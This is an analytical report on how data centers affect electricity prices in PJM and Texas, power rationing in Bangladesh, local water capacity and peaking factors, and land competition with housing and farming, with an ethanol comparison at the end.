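Capacity is only one part of the wholesale cost of power. *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the total cost in PJM rose 76 percent, from $77.78 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2025 to $136.53 a year later. Capacity costs rose 398 percent over that period because customers had moved from the $28.92 capacity price to the $269.92 price. Transmission costs rose about 5 percent.

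Higher capacity prices probably caused less than half of the total increase. A price of $269.92 per megawatt-day is $11.25 per megawatt for each hour. PJM buys enough capacity for the peak, so if average demand is about 60 percent of the peak, capacity costs perhaps $15 to $20 per megawatt-hour used. A 398 percent rise to that level adds $12 to $16, about a quarter of the $59 increase. Transmission costs were nearly flat, so most of the rest must have come from the price of the electricity itself.

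Data centers also raise that price by making PJM run costlier plants. Cold weather and expensive fuel raise it too, and data from a single winter quarter aren't enough to separate these causes. Gas and oil plants produced more power than a year earlier, while coal and wind produced less. Marshall also points to the closure of older coal and gas plants, the higher cost of new ones and PJM's slow connection process. The headline's 76 percent is therefore a poor measure of how much data centers raised prices. The monitor nevertheless describes the effects on customers as very large and irreversible.

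### 371 data-center projects in Texas

Zhou and colleagues modeled household costs in Texas if all 371 of the state's current and announced data-center projects were running by 2030. The projects would together need 38.9 gigawatts (GW). That demand hardly varies, while existing demand on the Texas grid ranges from 35 to 85 GW in summer.

The study links three models. The first represents the grid as 182 points and finds the cheapest combination of new plants, batteries and power lines that can meet demand in each three-hour step from May to October. The study runs this model with the weather of each year from 2019 to 2023 and compares wholesale prices with and without the data centers. The second model uses a more detailed, artificial copy of the grid. It removes one line at a time, checks whether the others overload, and adds up the cost of the necessary upgrades. The third converts both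 results into a cost for a household whose demand at the summer peaks is twice its average.

With 2023 weather, the average wholesale price rises from 2.64 to 3.77 cents per kWh. Grid upgrades cost $32.4 billion, or $2.7 billion a year, and add another 0.52 cents to household costs. The total increase is 1.64 cents, and 68 percent of it comes from wholesale prices. Households therefore still face most of the increase even if data centers pay their share of new power lines, because the higher wholesale price applies to power that households were already buying.

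These results assume that, on average across the weather years, 35.5 GW of power plants and 27.2 GW of transmission capacity are added by 2030. If companies built nothing, the grid would fall short by an amount equal to 9.5 to 13.4 percent of the electricity it delivered. The 1.64 cents does not include the cost of failing to build in time.

The increase falls to 0.92 cents if companies can build gas plants beside the data centers as well as at existing gas-plant sites. Power then travels a shorter distance, and the wholesale part of the increase drops by more than half. This option depends on land, permits and gas supply at each site, and the plants would pollute the air nearby. If they cost 50 percent more than gas plants elsewhere, the cheapest plan includes nearly as many new power lines as it would without this option.

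The location of a new load matters most when the grid is not expanded. Zhou and colleagues simulated the existing grid with the same 5 GW load placed at each of six sites. In Houston, Austin and two other places, the shortage was between 25 and 140 gigawatt-hours over six months. At Childress, a small town in northwest Texas, it was 18,700 gigawatt-hours because the lines there could not carry enough power. Even a 500 MW load at Childress caused a shortage of 496 gigawatt-hours.

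When the model can add both power plants and power lines, every site gets enough power, and the average wholesale price rises by almost the same amount wherever the site is, 0.41 to 0.46 cents per kWh. Choosing a good site can therefore prevent a severe local shortage, but it does little to protect households in the rest of the state from higher prices.

The model covers only May to October, so estimating a yearly bill requires an assumption about winter. The table is for a home that uses 10,000 kWh a year, half of it in those months. The transmission charge applies all year in both columns.

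| Case | Rise per kWh | Added yearly cost if wholesale prices rise all year | Added yearly cost if they rise only from May to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plants only at existing sites | 1.64 cents | $164 | $108 |
| Gas plants also beside data centers | 0.92 cents | $92 | $68 |
| Existing sites, and grid charges ignore data-center demand | 1.87 cents | $187 | $131 |

A home that uses 15,000 kWh would pay 50% more. Fixed-price contracts, which are common in Texas, would delay the increase but not prevent it, because retailers would include the higher costs in their next offers.

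Other assumptions change the size of the increase considerably. The total ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather is used. When the researchers imitate Texas's actual rule for raising prices as reserves run low, the wholesale part alone is 0.81 cents with 2023 weather, but 2.34 to 2.89 cents with the weather of the other four years. Developers may also never finish many of the announced projects. With only a quarter of the planned demand, the wholesale part falls from 1.12 to 0.67 cents, so losing three quarters of that demand would spare households only about 40 percent of the wholesale increase.

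### Why data centers could lower prices before and raise them now

The hypothetical auction shows how these results can be consistent with the highway study by Watten and colleagues, which found that data centers lowered residential prices up to 2024. If the target rises from 95,000 to 97,000 MW while supply is 103,000 MW, the capacity price stays at zero, and spreading fixed costs over more sales can lower everyone's rates, but another 6,000 MW of demand raises the capacity price to $400.

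PJM had this kind of surplus until recently. For 2023/24, it secured a reserve of 20.3 percent against a target of 14.9 percent. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom's hidden electricity bill* that PJM's record for peak demand stood for almost two decades, until demand reached 168.2 GW on July 2, 2026. PJM now expects summer peaks to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030. That is about 4 percent a year, well over twice the national growth rate from 2021 to 2024.

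The first high auction price also took effect only in June 2025, after the period the highway study covers. A utility elsewhere with idle plants can lower its rates by adding a data center, even as customers in New Jersey pay more. The earlier savings are therefore no evidence that PJM's customers will save again, and PJM's prices don't show that data centers raise bills across the country.

### Rationing in Bangladesh

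Where a grid already lacks power, a data center can take electricity from people without raising prices. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, examine Bangladesh, where the grid reaches nearly everyone but supply is unreliable and rationing is common. The government's AI policy calls for buying AI chips centrally for all its agencies but doesn't explain where the electricity would come from. Syed and colleagues call the result a "zero-sum allocation problem".

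In one model, a hypothetical cluster of 1,024 chips would need up to 2.35 MW, including cooling. This is far less than a large data center uses and would add very little to national electricity demand. Its local effect would depend on who gets priority for power.

Suppose a district's homes demand 100 MW but receive 80 MW. If the utility rotates the outages evenly, each home goes without power for about 4.8 hours a day. If the cluster then connects to the same supply and the utility exempts it from outages, the homes have 77.65 MW left to share, and each loses power for another 34 minutes a day. This happens even though the tariff hasn't changed and no one has outbid the households. Richer families can get through the longer outages with a generator or a battery, which poorer families may be unable to afford.

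The example assumes that the cluster is exempt from outages. If it shared them, or if its owner paid for a new power plant, households would lose less or nothing. Syed and colleagues identify a policy gap and calculate the demand of an unbuilt cluster, so their work is not evidence that AI has already lengthened outages in Bangladesh. The example does show why stable electricity prices can be a misleading sign in a country that rations power.

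PJM's cap creates a milder version of the same problem. Once the price reaches the cap, additional demand reduces reserves instead of raising the price, and someone has to decide whom to cut off in an emergency. PJM is working on a plan to connect large new customers only if they agree to use less when power is short, so data centers would face cuts before homes.

### Who cuts back

When power runs short, the first customers to cut back are those who have agreed to do so for payment. In its July 2026 auction, PJM bought about 7,000 MW of these commitments, roughly 5 percent of the capacity in the auction. PJM also has an arrangement for customers who reliably use less as wholesale prices rise, but it received no offers under that arrangement for 2028/29.

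Households respond only weakly to higher prices, and mostly after the bill comes. Watten and colleagues cite a short-run estimate that implies the average home uses 2 percent less electricity when prices rise by 20 percent, so its bill still goes up by nearly 18 percent. Lichtenberg cites a projection by the consulting firm ICF that rates in PJM could rise by up to 60 percent over five years. If households responded just as weakly to a 60 percent rise, the average home would use 6 percent less electricity and pay about 50 percent more. Households would then have to cover most of the increase from the rest of their budgets.

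Higher electricity prices are harder on some households than averages show. The example home's capacity cost has risen by $216 a year since 2024/25, which is about 1 percent of a $20,000 income and 0.1 percent of a $200,000 income. Wealthier households can also insulate their homes or buy efficient appliances, while tenants often can't. People who depend on electric heat can do little to cut their use except keep their homes colder, and those who fall far enough behind on their bills risk losing service.

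There is little evidence on how often data centers cause this. Lichtenberg mentions a Consumer Reports case of an Ohio resident whose bill reached $281 in January 2026, but one bill doesn't show how many people face high costs or how much of the bill data centers caused. The monitor's reruns count payments to plant owners, and Zhou and colleagues model a single representative household, so neither can identify who turned down the heat. Comparing disconnections by income and neighborhood before and after June 2025 would test more directly whether data centers are pricing people out of electricity.

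## Water: yearly volume, peak demand and local shortage

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the operator has to move outdoors. Evaporating water does this well and lowers the site's demand for power. But water is harder to transport than electricity. The grid operator PJM can send power across 13 states, while most towns depend on nearby rivers, reservoirs and wells. A data center can therefore strain a town's supply even in a country with plenty of water.

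### How evaporation saves electricity

A data center cools its servers in two stages (Han, Li and colleagues, *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, 2026). First, air or liquid carries heat away from the chips, usually in a closed loop that loses almost no water. Then equipment outside passes the heat to the atmosphere. This second stage uses most of the water, so a "closed-loop" data center can still need a lot of it. Meta is building one in Lebanon, Indiana, that recirculates the water around its servers, yet the company has secured up to 8 million gallons a day for cooling in hot weather.

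A dry cooler blows outdoor air across a radiator, so it can't cool the loop below the air temperature. An evaporative cooler can go lower because evaporation takes heat out of the air. Its limit is the wet-bulb temperature, which falls as the air gets drier.

When the air is at 38°C (100°F) and the wet-bulb temperature is 22°C, an evaporative cooler alone can provide the 29°C cooling loop that air-cooled servers need. A dry cooler needs help from chillers, which are in effect large electric refrigerators. Liquid-cooled AI chips tolerate a loop of about 40°C, so they need evaporation or chillers on far fewer days. But roughly a fifth of the heat in their racks still leaves through air, which has to stay cooler than the loop.

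Han and colleagues cite company figures showing that evaporative cooling cuts peak electricity demand by 10 to 35 percent compared with dry cooling. The yearly saving is smaller. In Nevada, one company's mostly dry-cooled data center uses 6 to 10 percent more electricity for the same computing than another that relies heavily on evaporation.

Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 0.67 kWh of heat, so removing 1 kWh of heat takes about 1.5 liters. One large operator reports a rate close to this, 1.55 liters per kWh, for its evaporatively cooled sites. The average for big technology companies is about 0.55 liters per kWh, because many sites evaporate water only on hot days or not at all.

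### Withdrawal, consumption and the national totals

Water withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a source. Water consumption is the part that does not return to the source, mostly because it evaporates. Homes consume little of the water they withdraw, since most of it goes down the drain and back to a river after treatment.

Cooley and Shimabuku's *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (2026) compiles figures for 65 facilities, largely from Google and Microsoft. The median facility withdrew 121,000 gallons a day and consumed 74 percent of that water, compared with about 12 percent for US public water supplies as a whole. A few heavy users raised the average to 436,000 gallons a day, and the heaviest withdrew 3.9 million.

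Their median is almost seven times what a large office building uses. Industry representatives, citing a 2024 study from Virginia, say that most data centers use no more water than a large office building. Both statements can be true, since many data centers in Virginia rely on dry cooling. Some of the 65 facilities may also be whole campuses, in which case comparing them with a single office building is unfair.

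Even the larger estimates are small next to farming:

| Water user in the US | Gallons a year | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers, on site | 17–19 billion | Consumption |
| Power plants supplying data centers, 2023 | 211 billion | Consumption |
| Data centers, on site, 2024 | 25–29 billion | Withdrawal |
| Public water systems | 12.9 trillion | Withdrawal |
| Crop irrigation | about 38 trillion | Withdrawal |

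The consumption figures come from Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers*. The withdrawal figures come from Han and colleagues or are calculated from the shares they cite. Farmers withdraw about as much water for irrigation in six hours as all US data centers withdraw on site in a year.

A much larger number circulated in September 2026. Amir (2026), in *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water*, reported that data centers in seven states consume 10.4 million acre-feet of water a year. At about 326,000 gallons per acre-foot, that is about 3.4 trillion gallons, or 16 times the national figure of 211 billion.

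The number comes from Ceres' *Water Behind the Watts*, published on August 25. Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on sustainability, estimated how much freshwater power plants use to supply data centers in Virginia, Texas, California, Illinois, Georgia, Ohio and Arizona. Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* explains that the estimate covers withdrawals, not consumption. Many power plants take water from a river, run it past their equipment once and return most of it at a higher temperature.

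This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Thermal power plants withdraw about 9 gallons for every kWh of electricity the country uses. If the seven states account for half of data centers' electricity, the Ceres estimate works out to about 37 gallons per kWh. The most likely explanation is hydropower, which Ceres counts as a heavy user of water even though a dam leaves most of its water in the river. California has the highest total of the seven states, yet *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, puts water consumption there at only 0.13 gallons per kWh.

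Bloomberg Law compared the 10.4 million acre-feet with the 8 million that California's cities use, according to Aquafornia's *Data centers use more water than California cities, study says* (2026). This comparison is misleading because a city downstream can use much of the water that passes through a power plant.

Chip factories also use water, about 2.1 to 2.6 gallons per chip according to the Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem*. *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones* (James, 2026) reports an analysis that attributes only about 4 percent of AI's water use to cooling and the rest to chip factories and power plants. Those factories and plants may be hundreds or thousands of miles from the data center, so their water use is weak evidence of whether a town near the data center will run short.

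### Why the hottest day matters more than the year

A water utility has to size its treatment plants, pumps and pipes for the day of highest demand. The peaking factor, which is that day's use divided by the average day's use, is 1.5 to 2.5 for ordinary groups of users. Data centers that evaporate water only in hot weather have much higher factors, and their peaks come when residents also use the most water and rivers often run low.

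Han and colleagues gathered these examples from utility data, contracts and planning documents:

| User | Peaking factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Housing project, Indiana | 1.5 | Planned |
| Data center with cooling towers, Phoenix | at least 2.2 | Estimated from monthly data |
| Hospital, Indiana | 3.0 | Planned |
| Data center, Iowa | at least 6.5 | Estimated from monthly data |
| Data center campus, Leesburg, Virginia | 8 or more | Planned peak, reported average |
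| Data centers in Prince William County, Virginia | 10 | Measured in 2024 |
| AI data center, Wisconsin | over 30 | Planned |

The measured value of 10 is the best evidence, because planned peaks include a safety margin that a data center may never use. The factor for Meta's Indiana site depends heavily on the average assumed. Its contract gives an average of 4 million gallons a day and a peak of 8 million, for a factor of 2. Han and colleagues consider that average a placeholder and substitute 1.27 million, based on Meta's existing sites, raising the factor to 6.3.

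To estimate national demand, the researchers took the water and energy use of 12 companies from sustainability reports for 2024. These companies run about 86 percent of the computing at US data centers owned by big technology firms, but only 22 percent at data centers that rent space to others. The researchers applied the resulting averages to both groups, projected growth to 2030 and multiplied average daily withdrawals by a peaking factor of 4.5. They priced the new capacity at $10 million to $40 million per million gallons a day, based on 17 water projects.

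| Case | Average day, 2024 (million gallons) | Average day, 2030 (million gallons) | New peak capacity (million gallons a day) | Value of new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low growth, constant water use per kWh | 68 | 223 | 697 | $7–28 billion |
| High growth, constant water use per kWh | 79 | 402 | 1,451 | $15–58 billion |
| Low growth, water use per kWh falls 10% a year | 68 | 118 | 227 | $2–9 billion |
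| High growth, water use per kWh falls 10% a year | 79 | 214 | 604 | $6–24 billion |

For comparison, New York City supplies about 1,000 million gallons on an average day. If their water use per kWh stays constant, data centers would account for only 0.6 to 1.1 percent of public water withdrawals in 2030, but 4 to 7 percent of public water consumption.

The upper estimates are probably too high. The high-growth case implies that data centers would use more than 900 TWh of electricity in 2030, well above EPRI's highest projection. The national total also adds up local peaks that fall on different days, and some towns already have part of the capacity.

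The lower estimates may be too low because they assume that peak use falls as fast as yearly use. An operator who saves water by evaporating it only on the hottest days can halve yearly use without reducing the peak.

Technology companies could easily afford even $58 billion over six years, which is a small part of what they already invest. Time is a bigger constraint. The project that will supply Meta's site in Indiana takes about six years, and finding and developing a new water source can take 20. A small utility may also be unable to borrow what it needs if the data center's owner doesn't pay in advance.

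### 0.7 million gallons requested, 23,000 used

The Wisconsin data center has dry coolers for its liquid-cooled AI servers and uses evaporation only for the rest. Because the local climate is cool, its operator expects to need water for cooling at most 480 hours a year. The facility will use about 23,000 gallons on an average day, or 8.4 million gallons a year, less than a fifth of what Cooley and Shimabuku's median facility withdraws. Yet the operator has requested capacity for 0.7 million gallons a day.

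Han and colleagues report that planners in Lebanon, Indiana, assume 500 gallons a day per home, and that one housing project there has a peaking factor of 1.49. By those figures, the Wisconsin data center uses as much water in a year as 46 homes but reserves enough capacity to meet the peak demand of about 940. The reserved amount is close to the average spare treatment capacity of US water systems that serve 3,301 to 10,000 people, which was 0.68 million gallons a day in a 2006 survey.

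The problem with a high peaking factor is paying for capacity that stands idle most of the year. With the same peak as the Wisconsin site, a data center with cooling towers and a factor of 2.2 would average about 320,000 gallons a day, nearly 14 times as much as the Wisconsin site. At $10 million to $40 million per million gallons a day, 0.7 million gallons a day of capacity costs $7 million to $28 million. If the utility charged only for water used, at a hypothetical $5 per thousand gallons, the Wisconsin site would pay $42,000 a year. Interest on the new equipment alone would cost several times that, and other customers would have to cover the difference.

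A utility can prevent this by charging for reserved capacity or making the owner pay for the upgrade. In Leesburg, a technology company agreed to pay $25 million for improvements that secured about 0.64 million gallons a day. Such payments protect current customers from higher bills, but the capacity is still unavailable for future homes. A county in western Virginia acknowledged that expanding one data center's supply from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day would limit the water available to nearby communities and hinder their development.

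### Building in dry places

According to a Bloomberg analysis cited by Cooley and Shimabuku, two-thirds of the US data centers built or put into development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress, where people and businesses already use a large share of the available water. James reports the same proportion for 809 planned projects. Worldwide, 43 percent of data centers are in such areas, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026).

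These shares suggest that developers give more weight to power, land, taxes and network connections than to water. They don't measure how much water the sites will use, since a dry-cooled data center in a desert may use almost none. Many people, farms and factories are also in dry areas, so without a baseline the shares can't show that data centers are unusually concentrated there.

Akinade and colleagues describe an index that compares a data center's withdrawals with the river flow available in a drought. For the same 250 MW facility, the index is nearly zero in The Dalles, Oregon, and 43 percent in Phoenix. The combined demand of data centers in Phoenix brings it to 103 percent. Because the index is based on river flow, a city with stored water or wells can exceed 100 percent without running out of water.

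The Dalles shows that a large river nearby does not guarantee a city enough water. Google's data centers there consumed roughly 550 million gallons, nearly 40 percent of the city's annual consumptive use, according to the University of Colorado Boulder. The city now wants to enlarge a reservoir on federal land in the Mount Hood forest, which would require an environmental review and federal approval. Residents have reason to worry about a drought or a delay to the project, but the evidence shows only that the water supply is strained, and does not show that homes have lost water.

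Akinade and colleagues also compare a data center's peak evaporation with the most water its utility can deliver in a day. At ten US sites, peak evaporation ranges from 0.2 to 134 percent of that maximum. Shaolei Ren co-wrote both this study and *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, so neither independently confirms the other. Still, with a range this wide, a national average is nearly useless to a town deciding whether to accept a project.

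### India and the United Arab Emirates

Syed and colleagues write that 271 data centers in India consumed about 150 billion liters of water in 2024 and that consumption will double by 2030. They give no source for the 150 billion figure, and it looks too high for cooling alone. It equals about 40 billion gallons, more than twice the on-site consumption of all US data centers, although the United States has between 1,500 and 5,000. It averages 146 million gallons per data center, compared with a median of 32 million for large facilities in Cooley and Shimabuku's data. The total may include water used at power plants.

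The concern about India doesn't depend on that figure. More than 40 percent of the country's workers are in agriculture, and Syed and colleagues note that data centers draw on the same river basins as irrigation. Their evidence shows a risk, but they don't identify a village or farming district that has lost water to a data center.

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the same 1,024-chip cluster modeled for Bangladesh would consume 34.3 million liters of water a year with evaporative cooling, about as much as 190 residents use at the country's rate of 500 liters per person per day. Immersion cooling, in which servers sit in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity, would cut this to 0.57 million liters.

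One such cluster hardly matters, but the planned Stargate UAE campus would draw up to 5 GW, as much power as about 2,100 clusters. If it used evaporative cooling at the same rate, it would consume 73 billion liters of water a year, roughly what all US data centers consume on site today and what 400,000 UAE residents use. With immersion cooling, it would need about 1.2 billion liters. The choice of cooling system matters far more in a desert than in Wisconsin.

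### What the alternatives cost

ITIF argues that these problems are solvable because the United States has no national water shortage and operators can choose cooling systems that suit local conditions. The engineering supports much of this argument. EPRI estimates that a 150 MW data center uses 69 million gallons of water a year with liquid-cooled servers and dry coolers, compared with 970 million with traditional water-cooled chillers.

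Dry cooling also takes more electricity, and generating that electricity may consume water elsewhere. If the 150 MW site ran at full power all year and used 6 to 10 percent more electricity, as in Nevada, it would need an extra 84 to 134 million kWh. ITIF's figures for water consumption range from 0.13 gallons per kWh in California to 2.1 in the Pacific Northwest, where hydropower is common. Generating the extra electricity would consume 11 million to 281 million gallons, far less than the 901 million saved on site.

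A more serious drawback of dry cooling is that it adds to power demand at the summer peak. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centers used at most 10.9 million gallons of water on any day in 2024 because many of them rely on dry cooling. Han and colleagues estimate that this peak would be 20 to 50 million gallons if all of them used evaporation, while the local utility had less than 30 million to spare. Dry cooling has protected the county's water supply, but the county is on PJM's grid, which is short of power plants. Based on the researchers' reference value for peak savings, full dry cooling there would increase demand by as much as 600 MW, almost a tenth of PJM's latest shortfall.

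Water capacity for evaporative cooling can be cheaper than the power plants it avoids. For 100 MW of servers, Han and colleagues estimate that evaporative cooling needs $12.5 million to $62.5 million of water capacity and avoids 30 MW of power plants, which would cost $37 million to $71 million at 2023 prices. At the $3,000 per kilowatt that New Jersey's regulator cites for a new gas plant, 30 MW would cost $90 million. The comparison assumes that companies reserve twice as much power as they use. If they reserved only what they use, the plants would cost half as much, and water capacity would often no longer be cheaper.

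Using recycled water reduces demand on the drinking supply. Recycled water and other non-potable sources, including seawater, already provide 24 percent of the water at the 65 facilities Cooley and Shimabuku studied. But evaporation removes recycled water from the river basin just as it removes tap water. If the treatment plant previously discharged that water into a river, towns and farms downstream will have less.

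Desalination adds to the total water supply but takes energy. Syed and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in the UAE, which gets 42 percent of its drinking water this way: more computing needs more cooling water, which takes more energy to produce. The loop is weak for modern plants because reverse osmosis, which forces seawater through a membrane, takes roughly 3 to 4 kWh per cubic meter. Desalinating the water for a data center that evaporates 3 liters per kWh would add about 1 percent to the data center's electricity use. Older plants that boil seawater need several times as much energy, and an inland city such as Phoenix would also have to pay for a long pipeline.

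### Where people have lost water

The most direct report of a household losing water comes from Newton County, Georgia. Han and colleagues cite a New York Times article from July 2025, *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door*. Its title links the loss to construction, so it is not evidence that cooling used up the supply. Timing alone can't rule out another cause, and establishing the cause would require records of groundwater levels from before and after construction.

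One new data center asked the county's water authority for about 6 million gallons a day, more than the system could provide. Upgrades for industry and future growth could raise local water rates by 33 percent over two years, compared with a usual increase of about 2 percent a year. Increases like this would be hardest on the 12 to 19 million US households whose water is already unaffordable by federal estimates.

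ITIF reports that some areas near Phoenix now limit all development because they have no more drinking water to offer. People who want to build homes there are losing access to water, but data centers are only one of many users behind the shortage.

In other places, data centers have had to wait or change their design. Meta may be unable to run its Indiana site at full capacity until new water arrives in 2031. In Uruguay, Google switched a planned data center to air cooling after the country's worst drought in seven decades and public opposition to the 7.6 million liters of drinking water the site would have used each day. West Des Moines Water Works in Iowa said in 2022 that it would consider new data centers only if they sharply reduced their peak water use. These utilities and governments did not let the highest bidder take residents' water. Some local governments have gone further by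 temporarily banning new data centers.

Poor records make it hard to know how many losses have gone unnoticed. Researchers in California requested usage data from water providers in areas where data centers cluster, and none responded, according to LAist's *Data centers are guzzling California's water. We have no idea how much*. Even complete utility records would leave out private wells, whose owners may be the first to lose water when a neighbor pumps from the same aquifer.

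## Land and the limits to energy growth on Earth

A town that runs short of water can build a reservoir or a pipeline, but nobody can add land. Land under a data center cannot be used for crops or homes as long as the building stands. Data centers themselves occupy little land, but their power supply could eventually need far more, especially if it came from solar farms.

### How much land data centers occupy

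*Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, counts about 340 data center buildings on 7,200 acres (29 square kilometers). Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, but the sites cover less land than its largest state park. They draw up to 5,050 MW, or about 170 watts per square meter. A solar farm yields roughly 10 watts per square meter, averaged over day and night, so running the sites on solar power alone could take about 17 times their area in land.

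The blogger Andy Masley, who thinks worries about land are misplaced, estimates that US data center sites will cover 1,400 square miles by 2028, an area equal to 0.3 percent of the country's prime farmland. His estimate is probably too high, because he expects the sites to draw 55 GW, which would need only about 120 square miles if they used as much land per gigawatt as Virginia's data centers do.

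New data centers are larger and more rural than old ones. White, Low and colleagues (2026) write in *Rural Americans are Concerned About the Impact of Data Centers* that an AI data center needs 500 to 800 acres. They cite a Pew count in which 87 percent of existing US data centers are in urban areas and 67 percent of planned ones are in rural areas. Three projects in Texas will take at least 16,000 acres, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). But Texas landowners converted more than 1.8 million acres of farmland to other uses between 2017 and 2022, and 16,000 acres is less than 1 percent of that loss.

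Data centers also take land indirectly, through new power lines and power plants, as *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) points out. The amount depends mostly on the power source. By Masley's estimates, powering all US data centers in 2028 would take 12 to 40 square miles of gas plants or 2,500 to 5,000 square miles of solar farms.

Access to power limits data center developers more than land does. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026) estimates that the country has room for another 24 to 78 GW of the largest data centers if developers keep choosing the same kinds of places. At the density of Virginia's data centers, even 78 GW would fit on about 175 square miles.

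### When a data center outbids a homebuilder

Even if data centers use little land in total, they can displace homes where land with good power connections is scarce. In November 2025, Amazon paid $700 million for 189 acres in Prince William County, Virginia, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Servers Over Shelter*. The seller, a homebuilder, had first planned 516 houses there (The Real Deal, 2025). Amazon's price was about $1.36 million per planned house, before any construction. The median home in Northern Virginia sold for $750,000 that year, so a builder selling the planned houses at that price could not have matched the offer.

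Amazon could make that offer only because the county had rezoned the site for data centers in 2023, despite fierce opposition from neighbors. Local officials therefore influenced the outcome as much as the bidders did.

NAHB writes that data center companies pay 30 to 50 times what developers are used to paying. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because it sets the price of land that is ready for a data center against the median price of all land in the county. A broker quoted by GlobeSt (2026) says investors paid $100 million for 84 acres of farmland in neighboring Loudoun County, roughly ten times its value for farming.

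Masley argues that data centers mostly don't compete with housing, because zoning rules, more than a lack of land, keep people from building homes where demand is highest. Data centers cover only 3 percent of Loudoun. But they took up 20 to 30 percent of the land developed in Loudoun and Prince William between 2013 and 2021, according to JLARC figures that NAHB cites. JLARC acknowledges that some of that land would probably have become housing.

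If builders had put houses on all 7,200 acres at the density planned for the Amazon site, Virginia would have about 20,000 more homes, roughly a tenth of its estimated shortage of 188,000. That is a rough upper bound on the homes lost, because many of the sites were never suitable for housing. In Elk Grove Village, Illinois, a developer bought 55 homes and razed them to build a data center campus.

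Studies disagree about how much data centers raise house prices, partly because they compare different things. Alvarez and colleagues find that when a county's data-center revenue doubled, its house prices rose by about 12 percentage points more between 1995 and 2020. The average county's prices rose by 109 percent over that period. Unlike their result for electricity, this result holds when they compare only counties in the same state. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* compares places that got their first large data center with places where developers announced one and then canceled it. Prices rose by 2 to 5 percent more where the data center opened. This comparison is probably fairer, because developers had chosen both groups of places.

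Comparisons of homes near and far from a data center give mixed results:

- George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) reports higher prices close to data centers in Northern Virginia. Good roads and nearby jobs attract both data centers and home buyers, so this may not be an effect of the data centers.
- Liu (2026), in *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents*, finds an average effect on prices near zero in Virginia and Texas.
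- The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026) describes a study in which the largest data centers lowered nearby prices by 6.8 percent.

These studies mainly measure whether people dislike living next to a data center. If a data center raised home prices throughout a county, comparing nearby homes with distant ones would miss the increase. Higher prices also do not prove that data centers used up land for housing, because Alvarez and colleagues find that local incomes rise too.

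A 5 percent rise adds $37,500 to the price of a $750,000 home, which benefits its owner and hurts the next buyer. Higher farmland prices likewise benefit farmers who own land and hurt those who rent or want to expand. The Arkansas Farm Bureau's *Balancing Data Center Growth with American Agriculture* notes that selling farmland to a data center could also raise farmland prices elsewhere, because US tax law lets farmers postpone tax on the sale if they buy other land. Janney (2026) reports in *Beyond Loudoun* that scarcer land, tighter rules and local opposition are pushing data center developers into other Virginia counties.

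### What happened when cars competed for corn

Data centers have not yet taken enough farmland to affect world food prices, but growing crops for car fuel has. US law requires fuel companies to use a set amount of biofuel, most of it ethanol made from corn. By about 2010, ethanol production used a third of US corn. That corn contained about 5 percent of the calories in the world's corn, wheat, rice and soybeans, four crops that provide around 75 percent of the calories in all food production.

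*Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities* (Roberts and Schlenker, 2013) estimates what this did to food prices. Prices and harvests affect each other, so a simple comparison of the two can't show how buyers and farmers respond. The paper uses the weather to separate the two responses. When bad weather reduces a harvest, prices rise for reasons unrelated to demand, and the drop in consumption that follows shows how buyers react. The bad harvest also drains grain stores, which raises the price farmers expect the next year, and the extra land they plant shows how supply reacts.

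Crop production and consumption both respond weakly to price. *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities* (Berry, Roberts and Schlenker, 2012) estimates that a 1 percent rise in price lowers consumption by 0.05 percent and raises production by 0.11 percent. If ethanol takes 5 percent of the crop supply, the price has to rise by about 31 percent, or 5 / (0.05 + 0.11), to make up the difference. Farmers then produce 3.4 percent more, and people and livestock consume 1.6 percent less.

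About a third of the grain can return to the food system as animal feed after distilling. Allowing for this, Roberts and Schlenker estimated the price increase at 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 14 to 35 percent. In 2012, Hausman, Auffhammer and Berck instead used a statistical model of how US farmers divide their land among crops. They calculated that ethanol raised the price of corn in 2007 by 24 cents a bushel, or less than 10 percent. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the 2012 study's figure covers only corn in 2007, before the mandate had reached its later size, while Roberts and Schlenker estimated the full mandate's effect on four crops.

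An earlier version of the study, Roberts and Schlenker (2010), estimated that the mandate cost the world's food consumers $155 billion a year. Producers gained most of that money, so the burden fell on countries that import more food than they export, including most developing countries. A spike in food prices had already caused hunger and riots between 2006 and 2008, although the researchers think other factors contributed more to it than ethanol did.

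The ethanol case supports the premise that supply may not keep up with demand, even though farmers replaced about two thirds of the diverted grain. Drivers in a rich country used a small share of a staple crop as fuel, and people who had no part in the decision paid much more for food. This happened because the law required fuel companies to buy ethanol whatever the price of corn.

Today's data centers take up much less farmland. Masley estimates that in 2028 US data centers and their power plants will cover an area at most 5 percent as large as the land used for ethanol. If all of that area replaced corn, and the effect on prices were proportional to ethanol's, world staple prices would rise by 1 to 1.5 percent.

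### When solar farms would cover the world's arable land

The world has roughly 14 million square kilometers of arable land. At 10 watts per square meter, solar farms covering all of it would yield 140 terawatts (TW; one TW is a million MW), more than 40 times the current average world electricity use of 3.3 TW. Electricity use would reach 140 TW in 27 years if it grew by 15 percent a year, or in 190 years if it grew by 2 percent a year.

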